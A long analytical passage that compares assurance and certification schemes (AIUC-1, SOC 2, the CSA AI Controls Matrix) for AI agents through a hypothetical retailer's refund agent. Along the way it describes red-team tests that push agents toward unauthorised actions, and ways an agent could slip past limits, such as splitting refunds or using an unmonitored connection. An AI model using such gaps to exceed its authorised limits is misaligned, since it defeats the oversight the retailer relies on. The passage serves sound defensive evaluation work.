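For the refund agent, validation could mean the payment system accepts a refund to the card used for the purchase but rejects a transfer to a new account. The cap would be $200. A rate limit of one refund per order would stop the agent from splitting a larger refund into several payments, provided the payment system counts refunds per order, not per conversation. The control text sets no figures, so the retailer chooses the cap and the rate limit.

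Under D004, an outside expert must then test the tool calls at least every three months. The tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its scope. The company should keep records of the tester's qualifications and independence, what the tests covered, the results, and any fixes.

### Logs and human intervention

Under E015, a company should log inputs, processing steps, outputs and related details, and store the logs with suitable retention periods and access controls. Optional controls extend the logs to the parameters and results of each tool call, tasks passed to other agents, human approvals, and the model's reasoning where available. Making the logs tamper-evident is also optional.

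The basic and full records differ less on tool calls than they appear to, because D003 already includes logging them. But suppose the refund agent passes a complaint to another agent, which decides that the customer deserves $150. The log of the payment call would show the refund but might omit the conversation that led to it, which an investigator would also want to see.

The strongest provisions for detecting problems are the alerts in B006 and the alerts in B002 for attempts to manipulate the agent. B002 also includes quarterly reviews of how well detection works. Neither sets a deadline for responding to an alert. Broader monitoring under C008, such as regularly sampling the agent's outputs, is optional. The retailer might therefore learn immediately that its agent had tried to reach the payroll system, but find out much later that it had been rejecting valid complaints, because a wrongful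 refusal does not cross a technical boundary.

The provisions on human review are weaker still. A company that selects C007 should define which outputs count as high-risk and detect them automatically, but a process for people to review the flagged outputs is optional (a "may"). If a company selects C009, the agent's users should be able to pause, stop or redirect the agent through means accessible to people with disabilities.

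Without C007, C009 or D003.4, a certified agent could operate without anyone approving its sensitive actions or reviewing its riskiest outputs, and without a way for users to stop it. Staff would still have some power to intervene, because the company needs written plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly invented answers (E001 to E003), and freezing the system is one example of an immediate measure in those plans. The control text doesn't mention testing whether the freeze works.

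Human approval can easily become a formality, which is a good reason to put technical limits first, as AIUC-1 does. That reason is weaker for decisions that no numerical limit captures, such as whether a complaint about a broken pram deserves a refund at all.

### The refund agent under AIUC-1

AIUC's submission describes a hypothetical case, similar to the retailer's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The company provides its settings for authorising tools (D003.1), its limits on rate or amount (D003.2) and its records of tool calls (D003.3). If it has chosen to require human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4), it also provides evidence of that. A tester then attempts unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope (D004.1).

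The resulting report gives the criteria for passing, the findings, any repair and retest, the remaining risk, the conditions of approval and a threshold for monitoring. AIUC has the organisation that deploys the agent, rather than the tester, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The retailer's enforcement would face a much harder examination under AIUC-1 than under ISO/IEC 42001. If its $200 limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, a lenient auditor might accept that as a safeguard, since D003 allows "safeguards or technical controls". But the auditor should also look for an enforced cap and would find none, and a tester who tries for $201 may well get it. The old direct connection that lets some payments bypass the gateway is harder to catch. An auditor could find it by reading the production configuration, but a tester who only chats with the agent would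 miss it unless an attack happened to take that route.

AIUC-1 covers monitoring, with limits. The retailer should have a log that includes the $201 refund and should receive an alert if the payment breaches a security boundary, but the retailer decides how soon a person must respond.

None of AIUC-1's 51 requirements covers discovery, meaning that none makes a company look for agents outside the certified scope. E009 comes closest. Under it, the company logs outside connections to its AI system, so an unregistered agent that called the refund agent might appear in the logs, but an employee's agent that ran on a laptop and never connected to the refund agent would not. E010 requires an acceptable use policy, but it concerns misuse of the system by its users, and the access reviews in B007 concern people's access to a known system. In its advice to regulators, AIUC suggests covering inventories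 of agents and tools, which its own standard omits.

The effect of this omission depends on how risk is spread across the company's agents. In the retailer's example, 1,000 forbidden attempts are spread evenly over 15 agents, so the refund agent makes about 67 of them. The existing gateway already stops 85.5% of a registered agent's attempts, which is about 57 of the 67. If certification led the retailer to stop the remaining ten, the share stopped across the whole company would rise only from 68.4% to about 69.4%. The real benefit is probably larger, because the refund agent handles money and would attract more attacks than most. But certifying it would not stop any attempts by the three unregistered agents.

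### What a clean set of tests proves

TecnoAndroid reports that AIUC's testing involves about 5,000 trials, including attempts to talk the agent out of its restrictions, questions that may lead it to invent facts, and attempts to extract confidential data. AI runs the trials and analyses the results, and people make the final check.

Suppose an agent passes every test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

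(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The bound is 1.5% after 200 tests with no failures and 0.06% after 5,000. An agent with a failure rate above 0.06% would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 5,000 tests.

Even at a failure rate of 0.06%, the upper bound, the refund agent would fail about 60 times a year if it handled 100,000 requests that resembled the tests. At the same rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

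The bound also assumes that all 5,000 tests check for the same kind of failure. If only 500 of them concern refunds, the bound for refunds is 0.6%. Many tests may also be variations on one idea. If 5,000 prompts were built from 100 kinds of attack, and the agent either withstood every version of an attack or fell for all of them, the tests would provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the bound would be 3%.

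In both Sensiba's description and AIUC's refund case, the company fixes the weaknesses that testing uncovers, which further complicates the calculation. Suppose the agent fails 20 of the 5,000 tests, its developers adjust it, and it then passes all 5,000. If the second round used the same prompts, the formula no longer applies, because the developers may have fixed only those 20 failures. The company would need to test with new prompts for the formula to apply again.

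Even a fresh test set supports a claim about everyday use only if it resembles everyday use, and adversarial tests deliberately do not. Most customers never try to trick a refund agent, so its failure rate on ordinary requests could be far below 0.06%. It could also be higher for some kinds of request. For example, if a payment system times out, the agent might try again and pay the customer twice, and a set of attacks could easily omit that case.

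The tests are still useful. They can expose weaknesses that paperwork would not, and an agent that withstands 5,000 varied attacks is very likely sturdier than one that fails dozens. But D004 sets no pass mark, and a certificate without the results does not establish that an agent passed every test. To use the formula, a buyer would need to know how many tests were run for each kind of failure, how many the agent failed, and whether the final round used new prompts.

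### What the certificates cover

Published announcements tend to name products but include little about their configuration. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, obtained a certificate for a suite that includes IXP, Agents and Autopilot. Schellman audited the products, which went through more than 2,000 test scenarios. UiPath doesn't claim that they passed every scenario at the first attempt. If they had, and if each of the three named products had been tested on a third of 2,000 scenarios, the bound for each product would be about 0.45%.

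Fieldguide (2026) announced a certificate for its Field Agents, which audit and advisory firms use in their work. The agents handle confidential client data, so the requirement to keep customers' data apart (A005) is particularly important for them. Fieldguide already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. In the announcement, AIUC co-founder Dattani said that auditors could now certify that agents are "safe to deploy for enterprises". AIUC was more cautious in its July submission, where it wrote that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

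*BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine described itself in November 2026 as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate. ElevenLabs calls itself the first voice AI company with AIUC-1 certification and AI insurance.

When a supplier describes a whole platform or suite as certified, a customer still needs to know which agents AIUC tested and with which tools. Even for a single product, the customer's configuration may differ from the certified one. If the retailer bought its refund agent, the certified version might have had a $50 limit and a test connection to a payment system, while the retailer's version has a $200 limit and an old direct connection that the supplier has never seen. A document dividing security duties between the supplier and the customer would help, but AIUC-1 makes this control (E017) optional.

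### One firm in several roles

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has long written about compliance certificates, welcomes third-party testing of agents but questions how AIUC-1 is organised. He objects in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define an AI agent. The vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. A vendor with a cautious agent and a reckless one could submit only the cautious one for certification.

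The vendor also picks its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser sees a risk that they will examine evidence less closely to keep clients. Companies also choose their certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001, so this weakness is not unique to AIUC-1. AIUC's own tests give some protection, because an auditor's leniency does not change how the agent behaves in them, such as whether it refuses a $201 refund.

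Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

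AIUC's staff help a company close gaps before the audit and then test the result. A certifier under ISO/IEC 42001 may not advise its clients on managing AI, because it would end up judging its own advice. AIUC-1 audits involve a separate firm, but AIUC accredits that firm and makes the final decision on the certificate. UiPath and ElevenLabs, which are both certified, are also technical contributors to the standard (UiPath is a "Founding Technical Contributor"). They know a great deal about agents, but they also have an interest in requirements that their products can meet.

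AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The argument has some merit, because an insurer that underestimates an agent's risk has to pay claims, whereas a rating agency could badly misjudge a bond without having to pay investors. Insurers also often use simulated tests to decide whether to cover AI risks and at what price, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, so accurate results are useful to AIUC for insurance as well as certification.

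But the reply applies only to agents whose owners buy the insurance, and only to losses that the policy covers. Wrongly refusing a customer a $40 refund, for example, is unlikely to lead to a claim. The Hindustan Times article also reports that AIUC has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance marketplace. If insurers there carry part of the risk, they would bear part of any loss instead of AIUC. An insurer can also accept a risky agent by charging a higher premium, which a buyer who sees only the certificate would not know about.

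More independent oversight would answer the critics better than insurance does. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' body, became a partner in October 2026. In November, however, Sensiba still named AIUC as the accrediting body. AIUC concedes part of the problem in its submission, warning that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". Although the record would still be short for a standard launched in 2025, AIUC could also publish insurance claims on certified agents alongside their earlier test results, so that outsiders could see whether agents that did well in the tests went on to cause fewer losses.

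## SOC 2 reports, alone and combined with AIUC-1

SOC 2 reports cover service organisations, meaning companies that handle data or run processes for other companies. A retailer that sells only to consumers would rarely need one. But if the retailer with 15 agents also sold goods on behalf of smaller brands, and its refund agent paid customers out of the brands' money, those brands would have good reason to ask for a report.

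The AICPA writes the professional standards for these reports. Only an independent firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) may carry out the work, as the compliance software vendor Ostendio (2022) notes.

### What a report contains

The accountant measures the company's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In practice every report covers security, and management chooses which others to add. Processing integrity is the most relevant to the refund limit because it concerns whether a system processes transactions accurately and with proper authorisation. If the retailer chose security alone, it could get a favourable report that had little to do with whether its refunds were correct.

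A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months. Deen Cadi CPA (2026), a Texas accounting firm that sells both, says the reports cover design and, "where applicable, operating effectiveness". A Type 1 report dated 30 June could establish that the payment system had a suitable $200 cap that day. If someone switched the cap off in July, only a Type 2 report for a period that included July would cover the change.

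Management's description of the system sets the boundary of the examination. It must cover infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data, as well as significant incidents that resulted from failed controls. The current rules for descriptions do not single out AI agents, so the refund agent might appear only as "customer service software". The AICPA proposed an update to the rules in November, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

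The description can also leave out suppliers, such as the company that provides the agent's model, and it can assume that customers run some controls themselves. For example, the retailer's report might assume that each brand checks its monthly refund statement. A brand that never checks it has less protection than the report implies.

The most useful part of a Type 2 report for a buyer is the list of controls, with the accountant's test of each one and the result. The results include any exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as described, such as a change to the agent that nobody approved. The accountant can list several exceptions and still give a favourable opinion if other controls covered the gap or the failures were minor, so a buyer who reads only the opinion would miss the exceptions.

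### Criteria that reach agents by implication

The current criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022, before companies used agents widely. Several of the security criteria still apply to agents, because an agent is software with access to a company's systems.

| Criterion | What it covers | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Access controls over information assets, with guidance that mentions an inventory of them | Whether an agent is an asset that belongs in the inventory |
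| CC6.3 | Access according to role, with no more than the role needs | How much access an agent needs |
| CC6.8 | Preventing or detecting unauthorised software | Which software is authorised, and where to look for the rest |
| CC7.2 | Monitoring systems for anomalies, including errors | What counts as an anomaly, and how soon someone must look at it |
| CC8.1 | Authorising, testing and approving changes | Whether a new instruction, model or refund limit counts as a change |

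The guidance consists of "points of focus", characteristics that a good control would often have. A company does not have to address every point, and the accountant does not have to test them all. The inventory in CC6.1 is only a point of focus.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser writes that the scope of SOC 2 does not include the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 targets, such as prompt injection. He is right about the wording of the criteria, but the scope is less clear in an examination. An accountant who found that the refund agent had administrator rights over the payment system could report a weakness under CC6.3 without a rule specific to agents. However, nothing in the criteria would lead an accountant who had never heard of prompt injection to ask about it.

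That may change, because the AICPA is revising the criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that a draft published in October adds points of focus on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and automated decisions. He does not list an inventory of agents. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier. If that date marks the start of the period examined, the first twelve-month reports required to use the new criteria would appear in early 2029. If points of focus remain optional, a company could still leave out the ones on AI.

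### The retailer's agents under SOC 2

SOC 2 covers discovery better than the wording of ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 does, because CC6.8, which addresses unauthorised software, is a criterion and not just a point of focus. A script that an employee wrote to run an agent is unauthorised software if nobody approved it. A point of focus under CC7.1 also mentions detecting unknown or unauthorised components.

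Suppose one of the three unregistered agents runs on a laptop in customer service, another is an online service that marketing pays for by credit card, and the third plans deliveries at the warehouse. If the description covers only the system that handles the brands' sales and refunds, it probably excludes marketing and the warehouse. It includes the laptop, but the retailer might meet CC6.8 with a malware detection tool that would not flag a harmless-looking script. The accountant would have to decide whether that tool is enough. The criteria therefore give the accountant grounds to look for only the laptop agent, and the accountant might not find it.

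On monitoring, the retailer sets the deadline for noticing a $201 refund, as it does under the other two schemes. A Type 2 report adds evidence that people met that deadline. If the retailer's control is a weekly review of unusual refunds, the accountant can pick several weeks and ask for the record of each review. A brand can see from the report that the reviews are weekly and decide whether that is too slow.

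Enforcement depends on the control the retailer writes down, which might be "the payment system rejects refunds above $200 from the agent's account" or "staff instruct the agent not to refund more than $200". The accountant judges whether the control is suitable and tests whether it operated. A lenient accountant might accept the second control, as a lenient ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might, but a SOC 2 report lets the buyer read the control and judge it themselves.

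### Sampling 30,000 refunds

Accountants often test a control by examining a sample of the cases it applied to. Suppose the payment system lists 30,000 refunds by the agent over a year, and 1% of them, or 300, were above $200. The accountant draws 25 at random. Each has a 99% chance of being within the limit, so the chance of seeing no oversized refund at all is:

0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

The accountant would find nothing wrong more than three times out of four. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one oversized refund, they would have to draw a sample of 299. If a sample of 25 contains no oversized refunds, the accountant can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 11%. For this agent, that rate would mean roughly 3,400 oversized refunds a year.

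A sample of 25 is a reasonable way to catch a control that fails often, such as a supervisor who skips most of the required sign-offs on large payments. But a well-built agent will usually fail only rarely, and a sample that small is likely to miss rare failures.

The accountant hardly needs to sample to check the refund limit, because a computer can search the whole list for amounts above $200. KPMG (2026) says that its new platform analyses all the transactions in selected areas of its audits, though these are audits of company accounts. A full search would find all 300 oversized refunds, but it would miss a $600 refund that the agent had split into three, unless the accountant grouped the refunds by order. It also couldn't determine whether a $150 refund was deserved. Someone has to read the complaint to judge that, so the accountant would again have to rely on a sample, with its limits.

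The list may also be incomplete. The retailer's gateway handles 90% of the registered agents' actions. If that share holds for refunds, the gateway's log contains 27,000 of the 30,000. If all 300 oversized refunds went through the old direct connection to the payment system, an accountant who checked every entry in the gateway's log would find none of them. The payment system's own list is the right one to use, and an accountant has to consider whether a client's list is complete before relying on it. The AICPA has proposed stronger provisions on evidence for this kind of work but had not issued a final standard by 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

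### Testing the cap itself

An accountant can also test the automated control directly by reading the cap in the payment system's settings, submitting test refunds of $200 and $201 from the agent's account, and confirming that the system accepts only the first. A program with a fixed rule applies it to every refund in the same way, so a few tests can support a conclusion about all 30,000 refunds if nobody changed the rule during the year. The accountant therefore also checks who can edit the cap and whether the records of changes are reliable. Similarly, the PCAOB's standard for auditing financial controls lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the control has not changed and the controls over changes still work.

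This reasoning fails if the only limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions. The agent might refuse $201 to one customer and grant it to another who words the request differently, or give different answers to the same request on different days. An agent that breaks its limit in 1% of attempts would pass a single test 99% of the time. It is also harder to establish that nothing has changed, because the supplier may update the model without leaving an entry in the retailer's change records. Repeated trials like those AIUC runs would help, but to support an opinion on a whole year, they would have to take place throughout that year.

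An accountant who tests the cap and then searches the full list of refunds gets far better evidence than one who looks at 25 refunds, probably with little extra work.

### The joint offering

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. Bramwell reported on 19 October that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide for accountants, describes the certification as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 that has already launched.

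AIUC is not a CPA firm, so it cannot sign a SOC 2 opinion. For AIUC-1, the audit firm writes a report, but AIUC issues the certificate. If the combined version keeps this division, a buyer would receive an accountant's opinion on the SOC 2 criteria and a certificate from AIUC for AIUC-1.

A single opinion covering both SOC 2 and AIUC-1 would be stronger. Accountants can already add outside criteria to a SOC 2 examination, which is called SOC 2+, and some do so with the HITRUST framework for protecting health data. The accountant who signs also takes responsibility for the conclusion on the added criteria. But the criteria have to be precise enough for two competent accountants to reach similar conclusions, and parts of AIUC-1 are loose. For example, a company following AIUC-1 caps its agent's transactions, but the standard doesn't set a figure. The accountant and the retailer would first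 have to agree on the $200 cap.

The two halves also differ in timing. The SOC 2 half would use the 2017 criteria until the new ones take effect, unless a company adopts the new ones early. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, so a twelve-month period could span several releases, and the report would need to identify the one the accountant applied. A Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended, whereas an AIUC-1 certificate covers the next twelve months.

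Combining the two makes sense for the retailer because each covers a weakness of the other. SOC 2 includes unauthorised software, which AIUC-1 mostly leaves out, and AIUC-1 has testers try to get a $201 refund. The benefit is smaller if the two cover different systems. A company could describe its whole sales platform for SOC 2 but submit only one agent for AIUC-1, and a hurried buyer might assume that AIUC had tested every agent on the platform. Companies could already get both documents separately, as Fieldguide had done by May, so a joint version helps buyers most if both parts cover the same systems and it lists AIUC's test results beside the accountant's exceptions.

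### How independent the combined assessment is

When the package includes a CPA firm's opinion, a professional body that AIUC does not control oversees part of the work. CPA firms that do this work undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine the quality of their engagements, and state boards can take away their licences. For example, the AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services, according to a notice on its page *System and Organization Controls*. It promises action against members who did not follow professional standards, and it refers unlicensed firms to state boards.

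The notice is also a reminder that SOC 2 has its own quality problems. In 2022, Ostendio complained about companies, some of them its competitors, that claimed to offer quick, cheap, automated SOC audits. Zeltser thinks promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The AICPA's Peer Review Board has since issued guidance to help peer reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

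AIUC's own conflicts of interest remain, and the AICPA can discipline an accountant but not AIUC. The independence rules for accountants mainly concern their ties to the client, not to whoever wrote the criteria. An accountant who relies on AIUC's tests must still evaluate AIUC's competence and objectivity, and that evaluation should cover its insurance business. Audit firms can also have ties to AIUC. KPMG has announced that it is the first Big Four accounting firm with an AI capability certified to AIUC-1, which makes it AIUC's customer in a market where it might later sell audits.

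Sensiba welcomed the collaboration as "an important evolution of the CPA profession into AI assurance", but it sells AIUC-1 audits and stands to gain from the AICPA's backing. Zeltser published his criticism of AIUC-1 before the joint offering, but two of his points still apply. The vendor sets the scope and picks the auditor under both AIUC-1 and SOC 2, so combining them changes neither. The AICPA could make a larger difference by accrediting AIUC-1 auditors itself, which AIUC does now.

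## The Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls and public register

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that began with cloud computing, publishes a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. It also runs STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), a public register in which companies list evidence about their controls. The STAR for AI part of the register is based on the matrix. Unlike the SOC 2 criteria, the matrix has a control written for agents. A company can join the register without an outside audit, so a listing may be much weaker evidence than a SOC 2 report.

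### 247 controls and five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance first released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025). The current version has 247, still in 18 domains, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026). These totals include the Alliance's older controls for cloud services, such as one that protects power and telecommunications cables, so they are a poor measure of how much the matrix covers agents.

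The matrix divides duties among five roles. The Alliance defined them in a set of guides that it issued in June 2026, including the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026):

- A model provider develops, trains and distributes AI models.
- An orchestrated service provider runs a platform that connects models to a company's systems and governs them there.
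- An application provider builds products for end users on top of the models.
- An AI customer uses those services and is responsible for controls within its own organisation.
- A cloud service provider supplies the computing infrastructure.

The retailer is an AI customer if it bought its refund agent. But if an employee wrote a script to run an agent on a laptop, the retailer is arguably an application provider too, which would give it further duties for an agent that is not on its register.

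The guides sometimes disagree on what a customer must do. Control A&A-02 requires independent assessments at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell customers only to review their providers' assessments. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) say an auditor should confirm that the customer does not rely solely on those assessments and that someone independent has assessed the customer's own configuration. The retailer could therefore follow the first guide and still fall short of the second. The stricter reading makes more sense, because the supplier's auditor would never see the retailer's old direct connection to its payment system.

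### The controls that bear on agents

The matrix has domains for identity and for logging, but controls in other domains also matter for agents. The auditing guide for customers gives the wording of each control and the steps an auditor should take.

| Control | Wording | Are agents named? | What the auditor of a customer looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCS-07, asset catalogue | "Catalogue and track all relevant physical and logical assets" | Only implied | An inventory of all AI services the customer has procured, with their owners |
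| AIS-06, deployment | "secure, standardized, and compliant application deployment" | Only implied | A process to detect unapproved AI tools, and a policy that covers "internal bots" |
| CEK-11, keys | "provisioned for a unique purpose" | Only implied | One documented purpose for each access key, and alerts when someone uses a key for another |
| AIS-10, outputs | "Validate, filter, modify or block, as necessary, output" | Only implied | Regular adversarial tests |
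| AIS-11, boundaries | "Establish security boundaries for agents" | Yes | A policy, training, approvals, monitoring and supplier documentation |
| AIS-13, sandboxing | "execute AI tools and plugins in isolated environments" | Only in the audit steps | An inventory, technical isolation, security tests and alerts |
| GRC-15, supervision | "human oversight and control of the AI system" | Only implied | Working procedures for oversight, with measures of how well they work |

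AIS-11's audit steps for customers are mostly organisational. The auditor checks that the retailer has a policy on agents, trains its staff, bases approvals on risk assessments, monitors how staff use agents, and requires suppliers to document what their agents can do. None of these steps involves finding the $200 refund limit in the payment system or trying to break it.

The steps for AIS-13 are far more technical. They include reviewing penetration tests, examining what isolated programs can reach, and checking for alerts on escape attempts. The steps appear in the guide for customers but describe an application provider, so an auditor of the retailer would have to decide which ones apply. Isolation also does little to enforce the refund limit, because even an isolated refund agent must be allowed to connect to the payment system, and a $201 refund would go through that connection.

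AIS-10 gives an auditor a better reason to ask about the $201 refund, because the adversarial tests should cover "excessive agency" (an AI system having more power to act than its task needs). The customer arranges these tests itself, whereas under AIUC-1 an outside tester does the testing.

Under CEK-11, the refund agent would have an access key that nothing else uses. The retailer could then tell the agent's payments from an employee's, provided the payment system records the key. Under CEK-13, the retailer should be able to revoke a key before it expires if someone compromises it. Revoking the agent's key would also stop the agent from using that connection, although the agent might have another.

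The audit steps for AIS-01 include checking whether the customer collects and reviews logs of access to its providers' systems. The steps for AIS-11 add monitoring for "inappropriate actions, or unexpected behaviors", which would cover an oversized refund. Neither control sets a deadline for noticing such a refund.

### The questionnaire and the register

To join the register, a company fills in the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire about how its AI service implements each control. Bregkou counts 320 questions in the current version. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* page lists the questionnaire as the document companies submit for both levels of STAR for AI.

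| Level | What the company provides | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The questionnaire | No outside auditor |
| Level 1 with a Valid-AI-ted badge | The questionnaire | An automated system that scores the answers |
| Level 2, as launched in November 2025 | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the questionnaire and its automated score | A certifier for the management system; an automated system for the answers |
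| Level 2, current version | The questionnaire and an independent assessment | An outside auditor, who extends an ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 engagement to the matrix |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* sets out the original rules, which required an outside check of the company's management system but not of its answers about the controls. The certifier might never have seen the questionnaire. The current rules are better because, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, the ISO/IEC 42001 route now shows that the company has implemented the additional controls and that someone has assessed them.

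Two Level 2 listings may therefore rest on different evidence, so a buyer should ask which route the company took and whether the auditor tested the controls in the matrix. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk were in the register, with Microsoft and Zendesk at Level 2.

Valid-AI-ted is an automated quality check that uses a large language model. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced it for cloud services and later extended it to the AI questionnaire. It can catch an answer that is vague or misses the point, but a well-written false answer could still score well.

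The scoring also favours persistence. At launch, according to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025), the tool sent its scores privately to the company. Members of the Alliance could submit as often as they liked, and others could correct and resubmit up to 10 times. This is sensible if the purpose is to help companies improve, but it weakens the badge as evidence. Suppose a poor questionnaire had a 10% chance of passing on each attempt because the scores vary. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be:

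1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

In practice the attempts would not be independent. A company that used the feedback would probably improve its questionnaire, either by improving its controls or only by describing them better.

### The retailer at each level

STAR for AI is for organisations that build, deploy or embed AI in services they offer. The retailer would fit if it also sold goods for smaller brands, as in the SOC 2 example. Its three unregistered agents are again the laptop script, marketing's online service and the warehouse's delivery planner.

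At Level 1, the retailer could honestly answer that it keeps an inventory and describe the 12 agents on it. No outsider would look for the other three. Valid-AI-ted might give the answer a good score for thoroughness, because the automated system reads only the questionnaire and can't detect an agent running on a laptop in customer service.

At Level 2, an auditor who follows the steps for AIS-06 asks how the retailer detects unapproved AI. If the retailer has no process for this, the auditor can report that as a weakness without having found any missing agents. These audit steps give the auditor a firmer basis for asking than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but AIS-06 itself does not mention unapproved AI, and Bregkou describes the auditing guidelines as recommendations.

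The marketing agent should be the easiest to find, because the inventory under DCS-07 should include every AI service the retailer has procured, and the credit card statement would show the payment. The laptop script is harder to find because nobody procured it. Under the steps for AIS-13, the auditor checks that the inventory is complete by comparing it with material such as architecture diagrams and technical documentation, which would probably omit an undocumented agent. To find the script, the auditor would need network or identity records, or a search of the laptop. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures, which allows such a search but does not require it. As under SOC 2, a narrow scope could exclude the warehouse agent.

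On monitoring, the retailer might write in its questionnaire that staff review unusual refunds every week. At Level 1, that statement is the only evidence a brand has. If staff skipped the review for two months, the questionnaire would not show it, but a Level 2 auditor who asked for the records could find the gap.

When asked about enforcement, the retailer might answer that its agent "cannot refund more than $200". The person filling in the questionnaire may have read that limit in the agent's instructions and believed it. An auditor who asks for the results of adversarial tests under AIS-10 and checks the payment system would find that it enforces no cap, but one who checks only the customer's steps for AIS-11 could still accept a well-written policy.

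A self-assessment still has some value because it costs little and the company publishes it, whereas a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can keep its Statement of Applicability private. A brand could read the retailer's answer about refunds, ask for the payment system's settings, and hold the retailer to its answer if a larger refund later got through. Level 1 is a good starting point for such questions, but it is weak evidence of oversight if the buyer never asks them.

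### New work on agents in 2026

In March 2026 the Alliance launched the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit devoted to AI security and safety. Its stated mission is "Securing the Agentic Control Plane" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), where the control plane is roughly the systems through which organisations manage and restrict their agents. A month later, *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reported that the foundation was taking over two specifications for agents. The first, AARM, is Errico's specification for checking each action before it runs, and he continues to lead it. The second, the Agentic Trust Framework, applies "zero trust" security to agents, meaning that a system keeps verifying a program instead of trusting it once it is inside the network.

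AARM could fill the gap in AIS-11, because a company following AARM would have to block a forbidden refund before it was paid. But the foundation's stewardship of AARM does not oblige companies in the register to follow the specification.

The Alliance also began work on a Catastrophic Risk Annex to the matrix, covering dangers such as the loss of human oversight. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026), the Alliance planned to identify relevant controls in the matrix, add new ones to fill gaps, and define the evidence and tests for them. The first phase was to run from June to September 2026, and the whole project until December 2027. In August, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) still described developing the controls as the first of three phases, with expert review and pilot audits to follow. The pilot audits are a good sign because they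 may expose controls that nobody can test, but auditors had nothing in the annex to apply yet.

The foundation's stated programme includes certifying agents, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Press Releases* up to early August announce no agent certificate of its own. Instead, since June, the Alliance has let companies in its register add the "AI Agent Trustmark" to their listings if they hold an AIUC-1 certificate (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Alpharun* (2025), for example, includes AIUC-1 for a company that sells AI coaching for sales staff.

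The trustmark makes the certificate easier to find, but it could mislead. A company could display the trustmark next to a Level 1 questionnaire that no outsider has audited. The AIUC-1 certificate covers the agent that AIUC tested, but the questionnaire may describe a much larger service. The Alliance is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so the listing is not an independent endorsement of that standard.

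### What a mapping between standards shows

Companies that already hold one certificate often want to know how much of another scheme it covers. A mapping is a table that sets the controls of one standard beside the nearest provisions of another. Bregkou reports how the matrix's 247 controls compare with five other frameworks:

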